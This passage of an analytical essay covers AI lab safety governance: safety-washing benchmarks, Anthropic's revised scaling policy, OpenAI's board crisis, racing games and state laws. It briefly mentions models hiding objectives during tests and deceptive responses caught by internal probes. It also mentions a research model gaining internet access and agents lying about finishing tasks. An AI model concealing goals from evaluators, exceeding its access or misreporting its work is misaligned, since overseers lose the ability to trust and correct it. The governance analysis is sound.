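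Johnson, in *The Responsible AI Cage*, judges organizations that adopt AI more harshly. He argues that their ethics frameworks and advisory boards mostly signal that they belong among those that take AI seriously, and that whether decisions change is secondary. He presents this as an anecdotal impression. Research on ethics staff at technology companies is more mixed. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes workers who try to connect official principles to practice rather than serve as "ceremonial props". *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) likewise finds that when policy is separated from practice, nobody is formally accountable for turning principles into outcomes. But it also finds that individuals inside a company may have enough discretion to narrow the gap, so even a policy that managers adopted for show can give a determined employee something to hold them to.

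### Capability work with a safety label

Safety-washing means presenting work or policies as safety measures when they do little for safety. People who accuse a lab of it may mean that the lab doesn't believe its own safety claims, that its measures don't work, or that it relabels ordinary model improvements as safety progress. Each accusation can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

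Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a way to measure how easily relabelling can happen:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position on it served as its capabilities score.
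3. For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' ranking with their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark near that level is hardly distinct from a test of ability. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. In this selection of their results, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model:

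| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
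| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Avoids echoing the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability, so a lab could improve its results on those by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind reported one such test, part of a bias benchmark with a correlation of 0.77, as a safety metric, although its creators had included it only for comparison.

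The choice of formula can by itself create the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One common measure, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. So a lab that uses the Brier score to compare its new model with its old one will probably report better calibration even if only accuracy has improved.

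Safety-washing can happen without anyone intending it. Ren and colleagues mention companies that want to look responsible, but also researchers whose work counts as safety research because they belong to a safety team, and applicants who adapt their descriptions to please grantmakers. The paper's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had earlier led the creation of ETHICS, one of the benchmarks the paper criticizes.

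Still, a test that tracks capability can measure a real benefit. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues would reply that this improvement was coming anyway, and that the same increase in capability makes models more useful to someone who wants a biological weapon. On their view, safety research should achieve what scaling would not. That seems right as advice on what to fund. But the correlations compare different models, so they can't show that a particular technique failed to make a given model safer. Some work also improves both safety and capability, as training on human feedback arguably did, and calling such work safety research is incomplete rather than false. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since.

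### Measures that may not work

A lab can work sincerely on a real safety problem and still fail to show that it has solved it. Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that governments now ask for evidence that current tests can't provide, such as proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Labs mostly test models by observing their behaviour, and a model that hides an objective during a test behaves exactly like one that never had it. A clean result therefore can't distinguish between them, however carefully the lab runs the test.

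Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the inference that people draw from it. A fragile claim may still be true. They say they are not accusing anyone of fraud, and they think behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased against some group. To check for hidden objectives, they recommend adding evidence from inside the model. In one experiment they cite, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Labs have the access needed to do this, but outside evaluators generally don't. A lab that relies on behavioural tests alone for claims about hidden objectives is therefore open to criticism even if it means well.

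### Sincerity, and how washing differs from drift

Insincerity is the hardest accusation to prove, because people in a decoupled organization usually believe in the organization. Meyer and Rowan thought that such organizations depend on everyone assuming that everyone else acts in good faith, and they called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". An email in which executives admit that a safety policy is only for show would be good evidence, but critics rarely have anything like that.

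Defenders of the labs point to what the labs have given up for safety. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, and Williams and Freund relay Karnofsky's account of how much effort it took to build the protections that its early policy demanded. This is decent evidence that the policy was not pure decoration, though even expensive measures can fail. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because organizations spend heavily on ceremony too. In Meyer and Rowan's example, a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner gets less teaching for its money but gains grants and prestige. A lab that depends on its reputation for safety might spend on safety for similar reasons. Sacrifices that outsiders never hear about would be more convincing, but they are hard to cite in a lab's defence.

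Other critics study what the labs say in public. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles from OpenAI's website and a set of its research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words for 75 concepts and read the passages that mentioned ethics. Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of 180 publications (17.2%). The article that mentioned ethics most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had contained the word. In 2024, the web articles mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times.

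Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics-washing and that accountability has to come from outside the company. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that OpenAI prefers to talk about safety and risk. The yearly word counts don't adjust for how much OpenAI published, and they can include words used in an unrelated technical sense. "Policy" peaked in 2017 because in reinforcement learning it means a system's rule for choosing actions. More importantly, ethics-washing is a gap between words and practice, and the study leaves the comparison between them to later research. Outsiders can find hints of such a gap elsewhere. Mentions of safety peaked in 2024, the year OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, and when OpenAI later filed its tax return for that year, it left "safely" out of its mission.

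Wilfley and colleagues also make a claim about drift, that OpenAI's framing has diverged considerably from its initial mission. But their counts show no use of the word "ethics" in the web articles before 2019, so OpenAI had no early habit of talking about ethics there to abandon. An accusation of drift fails if the lab was never any better, whereas safety-washing requires only a difference between what a lab claims and what it does, so a company could be guilty of it from its first day.

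## Competition between labs, and whether any governance design can bind them

Competition can explain much of what people call drift, but it excuses a lab only if the lab could not have held back without losing to less careful rivals.

### A game between two labs

Suppose that two labs must each decide whether to pause work on a dangerous model or proceed with it. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's:

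| | Lab B pauses | Lab B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A does better by proceeding whatever Lab B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if B proceeds. The same is true for Lab B, so both proceed and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of racing dynamics, in which each lab gains by moving faster than is safe because its rivals may do so. A lab in this position might break a promise to pause even if its values hadn't changed.

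A penalty of 2 for proceeding reverses the result, so each lab now does better by pausing, whatever the other does. If the other lab pauses, a lab gets 3 by pausing too and 2 by proceeding. If the other lab proceeds, it gets 0 by pausing and −1 by proceeding.

Now remove the penalty and suppose that proceeding alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a lab that rushes ahead may lose control of its own model. If Lab B pauses, Lab A prefers to pause too, so a joint pause is stable without any penalty. But a joint race is also stable, because a lab that expects its rival to proceed still prefers the 1 it gets from proceeding to the 0 it gets from pausing alone. Labs in this game need good evidence of what each other is doing more than they need a penalty.

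Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to the claim that AI is an arms race. Labs are building AI fast, but that doesn't prove going fast is in their interest, so an onlooker can't tell from their speed alone whether they are in an arms race. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If soldiers are likely enough, even a joint race could have negative value for each lab, and a lab should then pause whatever its rival does. Grace doesn't claim to know the payoffs. She objects to people who assume AI is an arms race, then use that assumption to justify endangering others or giving up on coordination.

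### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had specified. A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic loosened its restrictions for this reason, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to act.

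Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that this reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

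Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests could no longer determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, politicians had shifted their focus from safety toward competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

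Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. The company would have to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He also expects that while the evidence remains ambiguous, most people would see a pause by one company alone as a false alarm.

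Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But rivals exploit a one-sided pause in the prisoner's dilemma too. The case he describes differs only if those companies would also refuse a joint pause, and then no promise by Anthropic could bring one about.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had publicly rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replies that he meant only that the policy made those conditions clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka thinks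 Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, but that it should still answer for having promised it.

The escape clause is only a partial defence against this charge, because it applied when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic may now cross one first.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to favour it on balance. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They wanted the company to add cheap, unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and to lobby harder for regulation if collective action was really the problem.

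Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which does not oblige it to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the same basic structure of industry-wide recommendations, risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding but can still have an effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons safeguards almost three months early, though it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of meeting.

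A harder test came in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The threshold is met when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from future models, and had judged a day earlier that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Karnofsky expected such a finding to require a pause or slowdown under the old policy, whereas the new policy requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic dropped the promise less than nine months before it might have mattered. Karnofsky can reply that Anthropic found it easier to admit crossing the threshold once the consequences were less severe.

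### How OpenAI's board lost

A promise to pause also needs someone inside the lab with the power to keep it. OpenAI's nonprofit board seemed to have that power in November 2023, since it answered to no shareholders and owed its duties to the mission. It dismissed Sam Altman but had to take him back within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to OpenAI's "superstakeholders", namely its employees and Microsoft.

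The employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the board dismissed Altman, outside investors began to withdraw from employee share sales and considered valuing the equity at zero. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft promised all of them jobs, so they could leave at little risk. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had said months earlier that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. After Altman returned, most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

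The board's protection from shareholders was therefore of little use, because the board could have kept legal control and still been left with a company with few staff and no computers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes its account of people's motives as speculative. Employees may have trusted Altman, or resented a decision that took them by surprise, and their threat would have been just as effective. But their motives matter for the remedy, because changing how a lab pays its staff will help only if they revolted over money.

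### Legal forms, trusts and pay

The PBC form mostly permits directors to be cautious. Directors have a duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but Delaware courts rarely second-guess how they do it. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce that duty, so members of the public can't.

Nonprofit control creates a stronger duty to the mission, although usually only the directors and the state attorney general can enforce it. Research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, finds that they make decent profits and that some distance between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission. OpenAI's board had that distance, but perhaps too much to foresee how employees and Microsoft would react when it fired Sam Altman.

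Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. By early 2025 two had left and the others had not replaced them. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Such shareholders might sue trustees for losing them money, but would be very unlikely to sue them for allowing a profitable but unsafe release.

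The new RSP does give the trustees a larger role. They and the board must approve any risk report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risk with its rivals'. Since April 2026 the trustees can also request outside review of these reports and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These powers could help them spot a dangerous decision, but if they blocked it, they might face the same threat of resignations that defeated OpenAI's board.

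Safety-linked pay targets superstakeholders directly by giving employees more shares if the lab meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had lost interest in the mission could set easy targets. Research on similar environmental and social targets finds that executives nearly always meet them. Such awards also usually run for three years, while some harms may take much longer to appear. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that an outside body like the Trust could measure safety. It also discusses debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Selling this debt would raise cash for wages, so the lab could give employees less equity, but only if enough investors accepted a lower return.

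A stock-market listing changes some of these incentives. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a record offering, which raised $81 billion according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Ordinary investors can now buy shares, and some of them may care about the company's mission. Employees will be able to sell shares more easily, so their fortunes may depend less on future profits, but they will also see cautious decisions reflected in a daily price. If the listed company keeps the Trust's right to elect most directors, a bidder can't simply buy control and abandon the mission, as a bidder can in Hart and Zingales's model. Listing also brings disclosure, and Anthropic said in a filing for the offering that it had met its AI research threshold.

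### Labs that slowed down

In February 2026, Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier lab would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI paused some of its work twice later that year. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

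Anthropic followed on 30 November. Ortutay reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Dario Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Competition doesn't make every pause impossible, but these pauses may have required little sacrifice. OpenAI's third-quarter costs were roughly $230 million a day, or about $2.5 billion over the eleven days of its second pause. The pause surely wasted far less than that, because it covered only part of the company's work. The lost time may have mattered more, but outsiders can't easily estimate its value. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since failing to contain its own models would be a problem for it whatever its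 rivals did.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or hoped that the legislation Amodei proposed that day would slow rivals too. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a six-week delay accompanied by a rising share price probably doesn't meet that condition.

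Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more general reason to doubt that competition must erode safety. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. That is plausible for alignment that customers notice, such as an agent that follows instructions and doesn't lie about finishing a task, but less so for protection against a rare catastrophe.

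In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a leading lab also encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that even the best current safety practices are inadequate. He adds that recruits may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, and that this praise would mislead the companies they turned down.

Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough idea of how much delay a lab will accept on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has therefore accepted less than a quarter of the delay it wants for all labs, as the racing argument would predict.

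### Rules for every lab

Several measures now apply, or would apply, to more than one lab. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) describes the commitments that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made under the White House accord of September 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) summarize the state laws.

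| Measure | Main requirements | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Public safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
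| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |
| Amodei's proposals | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, a limit on AI improving itself, power to block risky models | None unless Congress passes them |

Of these, only the state laws are enforceable. They mainly require disclosure and auditing, so a lab can comply with them and still race its competitors. The fines are also small for a company like OpenAI, which took in $1 million about every 13 minutes in the third quarter.

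Audits could still help if the labs are in the second game, where each will pause if it can be sure the other has. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a joint pause would require the leading labs to take part and to have a credible way of showing it. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Their support is some evidence that rivals would accept a joint pause, though they gave up nothing by offering it.

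The government power to block models that Amodei proposes would be closer to the penalty in the first game. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already called for mandatory testing in June. By November he also wanted the law to stop the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Under his proposal, states could mostly go further than the federal rules, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint about lobbying.

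AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down today, starting with a temporary pause. Chinese labs would remain outside American law. To deal with them, Amodei proposes negotiating with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Amodei had acknowledged earlier accusations like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A leading lab might well welcome testing rules that smaller rivals can't afford, or a speed limit that protects its lead. But limits on the most capable models would fall first on the labs that build them, and would give others time to catch up. New York's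 law exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. The objection is more persuasive about details that Congress would have to settle, such as who licenses the testers and who sets the capability thresholds, because Anthropic and its rivals know far more about both than most legislators do.
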